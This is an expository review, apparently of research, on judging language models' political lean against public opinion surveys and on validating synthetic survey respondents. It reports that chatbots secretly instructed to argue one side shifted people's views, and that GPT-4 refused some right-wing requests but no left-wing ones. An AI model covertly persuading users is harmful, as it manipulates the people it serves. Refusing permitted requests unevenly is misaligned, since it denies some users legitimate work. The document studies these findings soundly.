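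These omissions don't overturn the main finding. If 5 percent of the sample were strong Democrats who should have been strong Republicans, correcting this would move the average by 0.05 × 7.2 = 0.36 points. The most liberal models are at least 3 points from the average. A 0.36-point error matters more for a claim that some model is exactly in the center.

Each model gave only one answer per item, so its score can differ from the average respondent's even if it matches majority opinion on every item. Suppose 60 percent of the public chooses the liberal answer on 35 of the 46 items, and 40 percent does on the other 11. The average respondent then gives liberal answers to 55 percent of the items. A model that always gives the majority answer gives liberal answers to 35 of the 46, or 76 percent, and would appear well to the left of the public. Scoring an imaginary respondent who always sides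 with the majority would show how much of the real gap this effect explains.

Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" for their results. In statistics, bias is a difference from the truth, and they argue that nobody has defined political neutrality well enough for it to serve as the truth, so they report only where models fall relative to people.

### From distance to bias

Other researchers do call the distance between a model's answers and the public's a bias. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) told GPT-4 to answer as an average American. They collected 200 rounds of answers to a Pew Research Center questionnaire and compared them with the weighted answers of Pew's respondents. They defined "left-wing Americans" as respondents who rated Joe Biden at least 70 out of 100 and Donald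 Trump no higher than 15.

They then measured how closely the answers of GPT-4 and the real average American followed those of left-wing Americans across 19 questions. The slope was 0.752 for GPT-4 and 0.447 for the real average American. If left-wing Americans' average answer was 0.10 higher on one question than on another, GPT-4's was typically 0.075 higher and the public's 0.045 higher. The difference between the slopes, 0.305, is uncertain because there were only 19 questions. Its standard error would be about 0.18 if the two slopes were independent estimates.

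The prompt asked GPT-4 to play someone else and stated that its answers would not count as its own opinions. A wrong answer is therefore a factual mistake about Americans, like those models make when they play GSS respondents. Motoki and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a misalignment of values and warn about "misalignment with societal norms." This wording implies that GPT-4 should share the public's average opinion rather than just know it.

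Similarly, *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) compares ChatGPT's political answers with those of European Social Survey respondents, and labels ChatGPT's distance from the center of the left–right scale "absolute bias."

Such labels rest on an argument that researchers seldom spell out:

1. The survey measures what the public thinks.
2. A neutral model would answer as the public does.
3. A model's distance from the survey is therefore its political bias.

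### What polls assume about opinion

Sampling, wording and mode all limit how well a survey measures what the public thinks. Two sociologists raised a more basic objection, which would apply even to a poll with no errors from these sources.

In *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling* (1948), Herbert Blumer argued that polls treat the public as a collection of separate individuals whose views count equally. In his account, opinion forms as groups with unequal power and organization argue with each other, and officials respond to those groups. Adding up private answers misses this process. Blumer accepted that polls suit elections, because each vote counts equally there. A model that matches the CES on gun permits matches the sum of private answers, which may differ a lot from the opinion legislators face.

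In his early 1970s lecture "Public Opinion Does Not Exist," Pierre Bourdieu argued that polls assume that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions are worth the same, and that people agree on which questions deserve asking. The last assumption is easy to see in the CES, whose policy items often come from bills before Congress. A model's score on these items shows its position on issues that American legislators chose to take up. Someone who thinks the important issues never reach a vote cannot express this by choosing "support" or "oppose."

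A tester who accepts all of Blumer's and Bourdieu's objections can still use polls to describe how people answer questions. The objections are more serious when the tester treats the percentages as the will of the public and therefore as a standard for what a model should say.

Public opinion also depends on which public is surveyed. The ANES and the CES have different target populations, and developers offer the same model in many countries. A model to the left of the average American may be close to the average in another country, and an American survey cannot show which country's average should be the standard.

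### Whether a neutral model would agree with the public

Public opinion can be wrong about both facts and people's rights. When the GSS has asked whether the Earth goes around the Sun or the Sun around the Earth, about a quarter of Americans have answered incorrectly or said they didn't know. A model that matched the public would have to do the same about a quarter of the time. In 1958, Gallup found that 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. A model that defended such marriages would have been rated extremely biased if bias were measured by distance from that poll.

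Defenders of the public-opinion standard can reply that it should apply only to policy disputes that facts and basic rights don't settle. This limit is reasonable, but someone has to decide where it lies, and many survey items fall partly on each side. For example, the CES has asked whether the Environmental Protection Agency should have the power to regulate carbon dioxide. A person's answer depends partly on their values and partly on whether they believe that carbon dioxide warms the planet.

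Even for policy disputes, where the center falls depends on which questions are asked. The 2022 items that Aldahoul and colleagues used include eight on police and four on immigration. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on immigration, health care and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Suppose a model scores 0 on immigration and 1 on policing, where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican. Its average over the 12 items would be 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67. With eight items on immigration and four on police, it would be 0.33. The 2024 set replaces the police questions with questions on taxes, so such a model could appear to move left between surveys even if its answers on each topic stayed the same.

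There may also be good reason for a model not to give an opinion at all, as with a librarian or a civil servant. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked models to answer "as an LLM" instead of as a voter, several refused to take sides. GLM 5 Turbo, which was further left than the average strong Democrat when answering as a voter, gave neither "support" nor "oppose" on any item when answering as an LLM. A user who never asks it to play a voter may never see the opinions behind that score. The models that did give opinions as LLMs answered in broadly similar ways under both prompts, so the role-play did not create the political pattern in their answers.

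Refusing isn't automatically neutral either. Motoki and colleagues found that GPT-4 declined to produce images of some themes from a right-wing perspective but declined none from a left-wing perspective. A model treats the sides alike if it refuses every disputed question, but not if it refuses mainly when conservatives ask. Dropping refusals from a comparison would hide this unequal treatment.

### The case for using public opinion

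Public opinion has some claim to authority in a democracy. In a 1995 address to American political scientists, Sidney Verba defended surveys for treating people equally, the same feature that Blumer criticized. People with money and education are more likely to write to Congress or donate to campaigns, while a good survey gives everyone an equal chance to be heard. If companies must decide how models used by millions of people discuss politics, the views of those people seem a better guide than the preferences of a few employees.

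This argument is a better reason to listen to the public than to agree with it. Democracy gives majorities the right to decide policy, usually through elections, but it doesn't require advisers or teachers to share the majority's view, or reference books to reflect it.

A stronger reason to use surveys is that they provide a check on developers. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three model families before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Most were near the political center of the CES scale before this training, and all three were close to the average strong Democrat afterward, having moved left by 1.0 to 3.4 points. Developers' choices in this training therefore seem to produce much of a model's political position, intentionally or not.

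PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* reports on research that also points to developers' influence, by comparing models with the cultures they come from. One of the researchers, Tijl De Bie, calls neutrality "arguably subjective." If it is, a developer's assurance that its model is neutral has little value, and a measure the developer doesn't control is useful even if imperfect.

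Checking a model against a survey average works best for comparisons, such as between two versions of a model. If the new version moves two points to the left on the same items, an error in the CES average can't explain the change, because both versions are compared with the same average. The survey can therefore reveal a shift that the developer should explain, even if it can't establish where the model ought to be.

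Defenders of public opinion as a baseline can also point out that no alternative is agreed on. Every other baseline involves a choice too, and the surveys at least publish their methods and data. That is a good reason to report where a model stands relative to the public, but it doesn't make the public's average neutral, because the lack of a better definition of neutrality is not evidence for this one.

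The check is more urgent if models' opinions affect people. Aldahoul and colleagues had 1,523 people discuss policy proposals with chatbots for three minutes at a time. Models secretly instructed to argue for one side moved people's answers by about 10 percentage points more than models without that instruction. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, even though the researchers had picked models with contrasting positions on each topic. A short conversation can't show the effect of years of use, but a model's position on an opinion scale evidently doesn't predict its immediate influence well.

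### Neutrality against honesty and harmlessness

The philosopher Thilo Hagendorff rejects the idea that a model should be politically neutral. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and discrimination, which are mainly progressive concerns. Honesty means following the best evidence, including on climate change and vaccines, where people on the far right more often reject expert opinion. The developers' guidelines that he cites do not include values that conservatives tend to stress, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity.

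Hagendorff concludes that researchers who treat language models' left lean as a defect are arguing against safety training. He argues that treating all positions equally would require indifference to harm.

The argument is convincing for questions with a factual answer. A model can't both report the evidence on vaccines honestly and copy the public's division over it. But most of the CES items concern topics like taxes, policing and spending, on which honest people who want to prevent harm disagree. Opponents of abortion also think they are preventing harm. The missing conservative values also weaken the case that the lean is inevitable. If developers left them out, the lean results partly from that choice and might change with a different one.

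The evidence doesn't fit a uniform lean either. In the CES comparison, most models were to the left of strong Democrats on health care, climate and welfare, but between strong Democrats and strong Republicans on guns, immigration and taxes. Some models were strongly conservative on particular subjects. Training for honesty and harmlessness may well push models left on average, but it evidently doesn't determine their position on every subject.

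Hagendorff's distinction between what a model should do and what people do is better supported. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 pairs of models, before and after this kind of training, predicted human decisions. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the model without this training predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. People in such games retaliate and hold grudges, while the trained models predicted behavior that people approve of. In simpler one-round games, the trained models usually did better. The study used games rather than opinion questions, but it shows that training a model to behave well can make it worse at describing people. A gap between a model's answers and survey results can therefore be a side effect of training that worked as intended.

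### Questionnaires and referendums in Switzerland

A model can also look left-wing on one set of questions and centrist on another. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this in Switzerland, where citizens vote on national proposals several times a year. Models first answered Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters compare themselves with candidates, and then voted on 48 real referendums from 2021 to 2026. Barmettler compared their Smartvote answers with those of 184 members of parliament, and their referendum votes with the parties' official recommendations. Sixty-six models gave usable answers to the questionnaire and eight to the referendums, and the table covers those eight.

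| | Smartvote questionnaire | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between how far right a party is and how much models agree with it | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Social Democrats or the Center party | 4 points more agreement with the Social Democrats | 22 points more agreement with the Center party |

A researcher with only the questionnaire would call these models left-wing, and one with only the referendums would call them centrist.

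Barmettler suggests that concrete proposals make costs visible, and that left-wing parties more often support change. A model that is wary of change would then agree less with the left, even if it has no preference between left and right. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large fit this account well. They voted no on 94 and 83 percent of the referendums, respectively, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

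Other explanations remain possible. Smartvote also contains concrete proposals, such as a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, so the comparison doesn't fully separate principles from policies. The questionnaire also offered four answers, while the referendums offered only two. Models could also have remembered the referendum results, because GPT-5.4's answers matched the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums. Center parties are often on the winning side in Swiss referendums, so a model that remembered the results would tend to agree with those parties. Memory could therefore help explain the shift toward the center, although Barmettler argues that it could not. Two models did about as well on referendums held after their release as on earlier ones, but each had only eight later referendums.

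The disagreement between the two instruments is therefore better established than its cause, and it isn't limited to Switzerland. When Aldahoul and colleagues had models vote on bills as members of the U.S. House, GLM 5 Turbo was one of the most conservative, although it had been one of the most liberal on the CES items.

Aldahoul and colleagues also gave five newer models 1,019 political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT, and had three other models judge the answers. All three judges gave valid verdicts on 883 of the questions. By majority vote, they rated 80 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to those questions neutral, 18 percent liberal and 3 percent conservative. These verdicts still show a liberal lean, but a much milder one than the CES scale suggests. The judges often disagreed, and one of them, GPT-4o, was among the most liberal models on the CES, so its standard of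 neutrality may differ from the public's.

One response is to combine several instruments. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) merges four measures into one index and concedes that any single method can be criticized for how it sets its center. An index makes the result depend less on one questionnaire, but it can't establish where the center is, because averaging four centers is also a choice about where to put it.

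### Other ways to define neutrality

Developers now mostly test whether a model treats opposing requests alike. A tester might ask for one essay for gun permits and one against, then compare how willingly the model complies and how thorough and well argued its replies are. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics and a language model as the grader. OpenAI described a related test a month earlier, with about 500 prompts that approach 100 topics from different political directions. Its graders look for faults such as one-sided coverage and a model presenting political opinions as its own.

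Neither test requires data on public opinion, so errors in sampling or weighting can't affect the scores. The tester still has to decide which requests are true opposites. Equal treatment can also be a mistake, since an essay claiming that vaccines cause autism shouldn't be as persuasive as one explaining that they don't. And a model can write equally good essays for both sides but still favor one when a user asks for its opinion.

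Another approach is to let users judge. In 2025, Sean Westwood and colleagues had Americans rate the slant of models' answers. According to the summary in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), people preferred more neutral answers and saw a leftward slant in those of many models. This approach measures how readers see models' real answers, which no opinion questionnaire does. However, perceived slant can differ from actual slant. In a 1985 experiment by Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters of Israel and supporters of the Arab side watched the same news reports, and each group thought the reports favored the other. The raters are also a sample, so who takes part could also bias the results.

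Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a definition of neutrality that accounts for disagreement between raters in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). Under this definition, "maximum equal approval," the best answer on a controversial topic is one that as many people as possible on each side would call fair to their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. For example, the definition favors an answer about gun permits that 75 percent of both supporters and opponents call fair over one that 90 percent of supporters and 60 percent of opponents call fair.

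The relative size of the two sides does not affect this result. If 70 percent of the public favors permits, a model that matches public opinion will favor them too, while a model that satisfies Stray's definition must be as fair to the 30 percent as to the 70. Having too many Democrats in a panel therefore distorts a test of this definition less than it distorts an opinion average, provided that the panel's Republicans resemble other Republicans. The definition does not specify who decides which topics are controversial or what the sides are. It could also reward a vague answer to a factual question if one side rejects the facts.

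Researchers can also ask the public how models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, and Anthropic then trained a model on the result. This gives the public a say without assuming that a model should share the public's opinions. Someone who strongly favors gun permits may still want a chatbot to avoid taking a side, and a question about permits alone would not reveal that preference. Such surveys still have the usual problems of sampling and wording. Most people have probably thought less about chatbots than about guns, so their answers may depend even more on the question's wording.

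### What government rules require

The U.S. government has made political neutrality a condition for buying language models without choosing a way to measure it. A July 2025 executive order requires these models to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools." *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget director, explains how agencies must apply the order. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

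That rule concerns intention and disclosure, so a model would not break it merely by differing from average opinion. The memo contains no survey, benchmark or passing score. Vendors must supply documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and test results, and give users a way to report violations. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The memo's only example of such a test uses paired prompts on political topics, which is closer to the developers' methods than to a comparison with the CES. The truthfulness requirement also rules out copying public opinion where it is factually wrong.

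Agencies have since written the memo into their purchasing rules without adding a common measure, as far as published accounts show. The Department of Energy (2026) did so in May. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October memo that gives defense officials contract templates they can adapt to each purchase. Two agencies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

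The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed a different test, based on deception. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), the proposed policy statement assumes that consumers expect truthful and accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its model for ideological reasons may be deceiving them. The FTC took comments on the proposal until July 31, 2026. Under this approach, a survey could be evidence of what people expect from a chatbot, but respondents' opinions on guns or taxes would not decide whether a company had broken the law.

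## Proposals for validating models without treating one survey as the truth

Researchers have proposed several ways to judge a model by more than its distance from one survey. Most of these detect errors in the model or in how testers use it, but few address errors in the survey, because almost all of them rely at some point on human answers taken from surveys.

### Matching the test to the use

Whether synthetic respondents are good enough depends on what a researcher wants to do with them. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, therefore separate three kinds of validity:

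- Predictive validity means that each synthetic respondent answers as its human counterpart did. A researcher needs this to fill in answers for GSS respondents whose ballot left out an item.
- Distributional validity means that the answers have the right average, spread and shape. A researcher needs this to estimate how many people favor gun permits.
- Substantive validity means that the answers preserve relationships, such as the gap between young and old people. A researcher needs this to study who favors gun permits.

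D'Ecclesiis and colleagues tested four models on a 2024 Eurobarometer survey about attitudes to AI in the European Union. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted individuals' answers best, but other models sometimes matched the spread of human answers more closely. Several models put age and education groups in roughly the right order even though their overall levels were off. The researchers don't combine the results into one score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary and could hide a failure.

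*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) compared GPT-4's estimates of experimental effects with the human results. GPT-4's effect was larger than the human one in 68 percent of comparisons from psychology and management, and in 53 percent of those from U.S. survey experiments. Such a model may be good enough for choosing a message to test, but not for deciding how many people to recruit.

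A combined score can also mislead, which is easy to check. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) scored 47 text-generating models on a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, using a weighted sum of five measures. The best model scored 0.813, about the same as a simple statistical model fitted to other respondents. A second group of 100 real employees scored lower than the best language models, so at that sample size the score can't show that a model is as realistic as people. Any benchmark with enough respondents could include a similar check by scoring a separate group of real people.

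Matching the test to the intended use does not correct the survey's biases, because researchers assess all three kinds of validity against the same respondents' answers to the same question wording. Substantive validity is the least affected by these biases, since those that groups share cancel out when the groups are compared.

### Checks that need few human answers

Some faults are visible in a model's answers alone. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) proposes three checks to run before paying for a human survey. The paper tries these checks on a task in which models, playing men or women, rated how much 160 claims could harm particular groups.

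One check is whether a model's answers are logically consistent. If a model rates a claim 3 when answering as a man and 5 when answering as a woman, its rating for the average person has to fall between 3 and 5. Otherwise, at least one of the three ratings is wrong. Mistral Large failed this check on all four divisive topics: abortion, Black Americans, illegal immigration and LGBTQ issues.

Researchers can also check whether answers stay stable when a developer updates a model. Between June 2023 and January 2024, GPT-3.5's ratings of claims about Black Americans moved by about 2 points when it answered as men and by 0.5 when it answered as women. A researcher who repeated a study after the update could have mistaken this for a change in men's opinions.

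The remaining check compares a model's answers with what experts expect. Neumann and colleagues expected men and women to differ on abortion but not on harmless statements such as "A circle is round." GPT-3.5 and Titan showed a gender gap on both, while GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral Large showed no significant gap on either. No model passed all three checks. These models are old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the checks are easy to repeat.

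The consistency and stability checks use no human data, so survey sampling and wording can't bias them. But a model can pass both and still be wrong about people, for example if it always underestimates support for gun permits by 20 points. The check against expectations can reintroduce survey bias. Neumann and colleagues chose their topics partly from ANES findings about where men and women disagree, so an error in the ANES could become an expectation that a model has to meet.

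### Tracing errors to their source

Total Simulated Survey Error, a scheme that Indira Sen and colleagues published in 2026, adapts total survey error to language models. As Suchecki and Florès describe it, the scheme assigns errors to the stages in designing a simulation, such as choosing the personas. In a case study on vote choice in the 2024 ANES, adding attitudes such as party and ideology to the personas improved the results most consistently, which is unsurprising because party alone predicts most votes.

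Looking at each stage separately matters because errors can cancel. In an example from Hou and Wang, a population consists of two equal groups, in which 30 and 70 percent hold a view. A silicon sample has too many people from the first group, 70 percent instead of 50, and overstates support by 10 points in both:

real share = 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 70 = 50 percent

simulated share = 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52 percent

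The total is almost right. If the researcher corrects the group sizes, it rises to 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 60 percent. A tester who saw only the totals would conclude that the correction had made the model worse, when it had exposed an existing error.

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tests whole sets of answers for errors, using 100 items and 5,453 respondents from the 2024 ANES and American data from the World Values Survey. For each human respondent, the test finds the synthetic respondent with the most similar answers and compares the distance between the two with the usual distances between people. According to Suchecki and Florès, all six models left some people without a close match. Under the main settings, the models did worse than a method that drew each answer at random from the human percentages, independently of the person's other answers.

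Both methods describe how a simulation differs from the survey, so if a certain kind of person never answers the ANES, a model can leave such people out without lowering its score.

### Correcting a model with a small human sample

A different approach accepts that the model is biased and estimates the bias. Researchers ask the model to predict everyone's answer, interview a small number of people, and use the differences to adjust the total:

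estimate = average model prediction + average of (human answer − model prediction) among the people interviewed

Suppose a model predicts that 70 percent of adults favor gun permits. Researchers then interview 100 people, for whom the model predicted 71 percent, and find that 63 percent are in favor. The correction is 63 − 71 = −8 points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 8 = 62 percent. Statisticians call this rectification. If the people interviewed are a random sample and all of them answer, the corrected estimate is right on average, even if the model's predictions are poor.

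The quality of the model affects the precision of the estimate. With the best adjustment and a very large number of predictions, *n* interviews are worth about:

effective number of interviews = n ÷ (1 − r²)

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's predictions and people's answers. With a correlation of 0.6, 100 interviews are worth about 156. In Suchecki and Florès's European test, the correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash was only 0.28, which would make 100 interviews worth about 109.

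In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested rectification on a question about diet and two Pew questions, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. They compared two ways of prompting models with two ways of fine-tuning them (training them further on survey answers). Each correction used 100 human answers. The table shows the range across the four methods, averaged over the three questions.

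| | Average error, percent of the true value | What 100 interviews are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 35–86 | – |
| Model with the plain correction | 7–19 | 57–68 |
| Model with the tuned correction | 3–5 | 101–107 |

The plain correction is the formula above. It removed most of the error but made the estimates less precise than the 100 interviews would have been without a model, because the models' mistakes varied so much from person to person. The tuned correction multiplies every prediction by a number, λ, between 0 and 1:

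estimate = λ × average model prediction + average of (human answer − λ × model prediction)

If λ is 0, the formula gives the average of the interviews and doesn't use the model. Krsteski and colleagues chose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and it averaged 0.15 for the diet question and 0.3 and 0.05 for the two Pew questions. The low error in the last row therefore comes mostly from the human answers. In the best single result, on diet, adding the model made 100 interviews as useful as 114.

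They also tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction. On the diet question, the error was lowest when they used 20 percent for fine-tuning and 80 percent for correction. Correcting the total reduced the error for six of the seven groups they checked but raised it from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women.

### What the correction inherits from the sample

The guarantee fails if the people interviewed are not a random sample. Suppose the true support for gun permits is 62 percent, but supporters are more willing to be interviewed than opponents of the same age, education and party. The interviews then show 66 percent. If the model predicts 70 percent for both the people interviewed and everyone else, the plain correction gives:

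70 + (66 − 70) = 66 percent

If the model had been right from the start, the correction would have made it wrong:

62 + (66 − 62) = 66 percent

The estimate settles 4 points too high in both cases. More interviews only narrow the margin of error around 66. Tuning λ doesn't help either, because λ drops out of the sum when the model's average is the same for both groups.

Argyle and colleagues' 2020 results suggest that this could happen in practice. GPT-3's estimate of Trump's vote share was within a point of the official result, while the share among ANES respondents was more than 6 points too low. Rectification with those respondents would have replaced GPT-3's nearly correct estimate with the ANES figure.

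Krsteski and colleagues acknowledge that they treat survey answers as the truth and assume simple random sampling. Weights can remove the bias that comes from known traits. For the remaining bias, Hou and Wang suggest reporting how wrong the result could be. If a researcher thinks selection could shift the correction by up to 4 points in each party, the national estimate could be off by up to 4 points and the gap between the parties by up to 8. The 4-point limit is still a judgment, but reporting it lets readers dispute it.

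Uncorrected simulated answers need wider margins of error than the usual formula gives. In another of Hou and Wang's examples, the true share is 45 percent and a model's is 50. With 100 simulated answers, the usual 95 percent interval contains the true share 81 percent of the time. With 1,000, that falls to 11 percent, because the interval shrinks around the wrong number. To address this, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations*, limit how many simulated answers a researcher may count. Their method sets the limit using questions with known human answers, so a bias shared by those answers carries over. It also guarantees 95 percent coverage only on average across questions, so if the interval works 99 percent of the time for nine questions in ten, it can work just 59 percent of the time for the tenth.

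### Checks from outside the survey

Official records can reveal survey errors that comparing a model with the survey cannot. Election results can be used to check reported votes, and voter files to check reported turnout. Suppose 800 of 1,000 respondents say they voted, but records confirm only 680. A model that predicts 700 voters is 100 below the reported number and only 20 above the confirmed number. Which error matters depends on whether the tester wants to predict answers or behavior, but without the voter file the tester would see only the larger one.

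Census Bureau figures can serve the same purpose for facts about people's lives. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, for example, compared models with the American Community Survey. The law requires people to answer this survey, so nonresponse is a much smaller problem than in the ANES or GSS. However, a model that accurately estimates how many Americans have health insurance may still be poor at estimating what they think of it.

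There is seldom an outside check on attitudes because they are usually not recorded until somebody asks about them. Referendums come closest, since they provide an official count of answers to a policy question. In November 2024, for example, 57 percent of Florida voters supported a constitutional amendment to protect abortion rights. But that count covers only people who voted, on one legal text, after months of campaigning. It is therefore a poor check on a GSS item about abortion, though a good one on a poll of Florida voters about that amendment.

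External checks are most useful for judging the sample. If a survey gets turnout and the vote wrong, its opinion figures deserve less trust. Accurate estimates are some reassurance if the survey wasn't weighted to match the election results, though people who answer surveys may still differ from others who voted the same way.

### Scoring against several wordings and surveys

A tester can't say which wording of a question is right, but can score the model against each one and report all the results. The invented model from the "welfare" example scored from 0.69 to 0.97, depending on the wording. The range is more useful to readers than an average, because they can see from it that the choice of wording matters more than most differences between models.

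The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) does something similar with the order of answers. In 2024, the ANES asked new web respondents how much attention they pay to politics, and offered the answers in one order to 1,067 English speakers and in reverse to 974. The benchmark gives the model the same order as the person it is playing, so a tester can compare the model's change between the two orders with the change among people. Averaging the model's answers over every order would prevent this comparison. The benchmark also checks how much the results change when the ANES weights are applied.

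One objection to reporting a range is that a model can easily fall inside a wide one, so a developer could pick the most flattering end. Requiring developers to test the model with the same wording given to the people it is scored against prevents this. The more serious objection is that surveys can share a bias. If people who distrust institutions avoid the ANES, the GSS and Pew alike, the three surveys will agree and the range will be narrow but wrong.

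A tester should also decide beforehand how large a gap between the model and the survey is acceptable. Suppose the limit is 5 points, and the measured gap is 3 points with an interval from 0 to 6. The gap isn't clearly different from zero, but it could also be more than 5 points. Under the equivalence test that Hou and Wang recommend, the whole interval has to fall within the limit. With small groups it rarely will, and the tester should then report that the survey is too small to show whether the model is close enough.

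### What a benchmark should disclose

Readers can judge these problems only if testers describe the human data. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), requires researchers to disclose which tasks they gave to AI, how many human respondents took part, and how people checked the results. It advises against using synthetic answers except in clearly labeled pretests, pilots and exploratory work, and warns that a model's success at one task doesn't carry over to similar ones.

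That guidance is for people who run surveys. Someone who scores models against a survey needs to disclose different things, and a few lines are enough. These entries are for an imaginary benchmark:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population | Adults in U.S. households who speak English or Spanish |
| File and weights | GSS 2024 single-year file, with the weight that corrects for nonresponse |
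| Wording | "Assistance to the poor," eleventh in a list of 11 problems; the model saw it alone |
| Mode | Web and interviewer answers combined |
| Dropped answers | "Don't know" from 8 percent of people; refusals in 3 percent of the model's replies |
| Precision | Effective sample size and noise ceiling for each group |

Disclosure lets another researcher repeat the test with a different weight or wording and see whether the ranking of models stays the same, but it doesn't remove any bias.

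### The case for imperfect probability surveys

A survey researcher could accept all these criticisms and still prefer the ANES or GSS to the alternatives. In a probability sample, the main doubt concerns the people who didn't respond. Researchers can count those people, compare their neighborhoods with others and estimate how different they would have to be to change a result, but they can't do this for the text that shaped a language model's answers.

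Surveys also tend to have smaller errors than simulated answers. Hou and Wang cite a Pew test in which simulated answers missed the human percentages by about 12 points on average, across nearly 300 questions. A good survey can be several points off, but a typical error of 12 points would be extraordinary. Hou and Wang also calculate how much weight to give each source when combining them. If an unbiased survey of 100 people has a standard error of 5 points, and a model's estimate has a standard error of 1 point but a bias of 10, the model's estimate should get only about 20 percent of the weight, compared with the 96 percent it would get if a researcher ignored the bias.

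In *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research* (*Nature*, 2026), Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues discuss whether AI will make surveys obsolete. They consider synthetic respondents a real risk to the field but point out that survey research has adapted to new technology many times before. The essay presents no new data, and five of its nine authors also worked on the AAPOR guidance, so the essay and the guidance are not independent endorsements.

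Others object on principle to replacing human respondents with models. "Polling is fundamentally about humans," Pew's Courtney Kennedy says in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* warns that substituting generated answers for human ones could disconnect the study of public opinion from the public. Opinions change with events, and researchers have to ask people to find out how.

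This is a convincing argument for treating surveys rather than simulations as evidence of opinion, but a weaker one for treating a survey as exact. A survey that is 4 points off can still be used to reject a model that is 20 points off, but not to rank two models whose answers differ by less than the survey's likely error.

### Who will pay for the next surveys

Almost every remedy above requires new human answers, and the ANES and GSS depend on support from the NSF's Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences to collect them. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, proposes to dismantle the directorate and move its remaining work to other parts of the NSF.

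The agency seems to have started early. The Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), which lobbies for the field, reports in *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026) that the NSF opened 12 calls for basic research on August 17, none of them from this directorate. Eight days later, the NSF removed political science and other fields from its graduate fellowships. McMurray values the new funding at $1.5 billion and adds that the NSF has not replaced the directorate's departing program officers, the staff who manage grants. In April, COSSA's *SBE Messaging Guide* (2026) warned, based on rumored figures, that the directorate's share of the NSF budget could fall to 1 percent that year.

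Congress has been more supportive. In January 2026 it agreed on a compromise budget for the NSF, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *U.S. Science Funding Update* (2026). In a letter released in May, APSA's presidents thanked senators for continuing to fund the social sciences, though at a reduced level, and asked them to prevent the directorate's closure (APSA 2026). In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) concludes that the appropriations committees have defended the agency for the past 20 years, and looks to them for action in December.

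None of these steps cancels a survey, and the ANES and GSS could continue under another part of the NSF. Rounds that still need money are at greater risk. On the usual schedule, the next presidential ANES and a GSS round both fall in 2028, and survey offices have to design questionnaires and draw samples well before then. A smaller budget could mean fewer interviews, fewer follow-ups with reluctant people or less interviewing in person. Each would make the data a weaker check on models, even if the surveys continued with the same questions.

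The CES is less exposed to funding cuts because the participating teams pay for their own samples, although some of that money probably comes from research grants. If the CES continued while the ANES and GSS shrank, testers would rely more on an opt-in panel. Pew's researchers warn that opt-in surveys are increasingly vulnerable to people who use AI to complete questionnaires for money. Testers could end up scoring a language model against answers written by another model.
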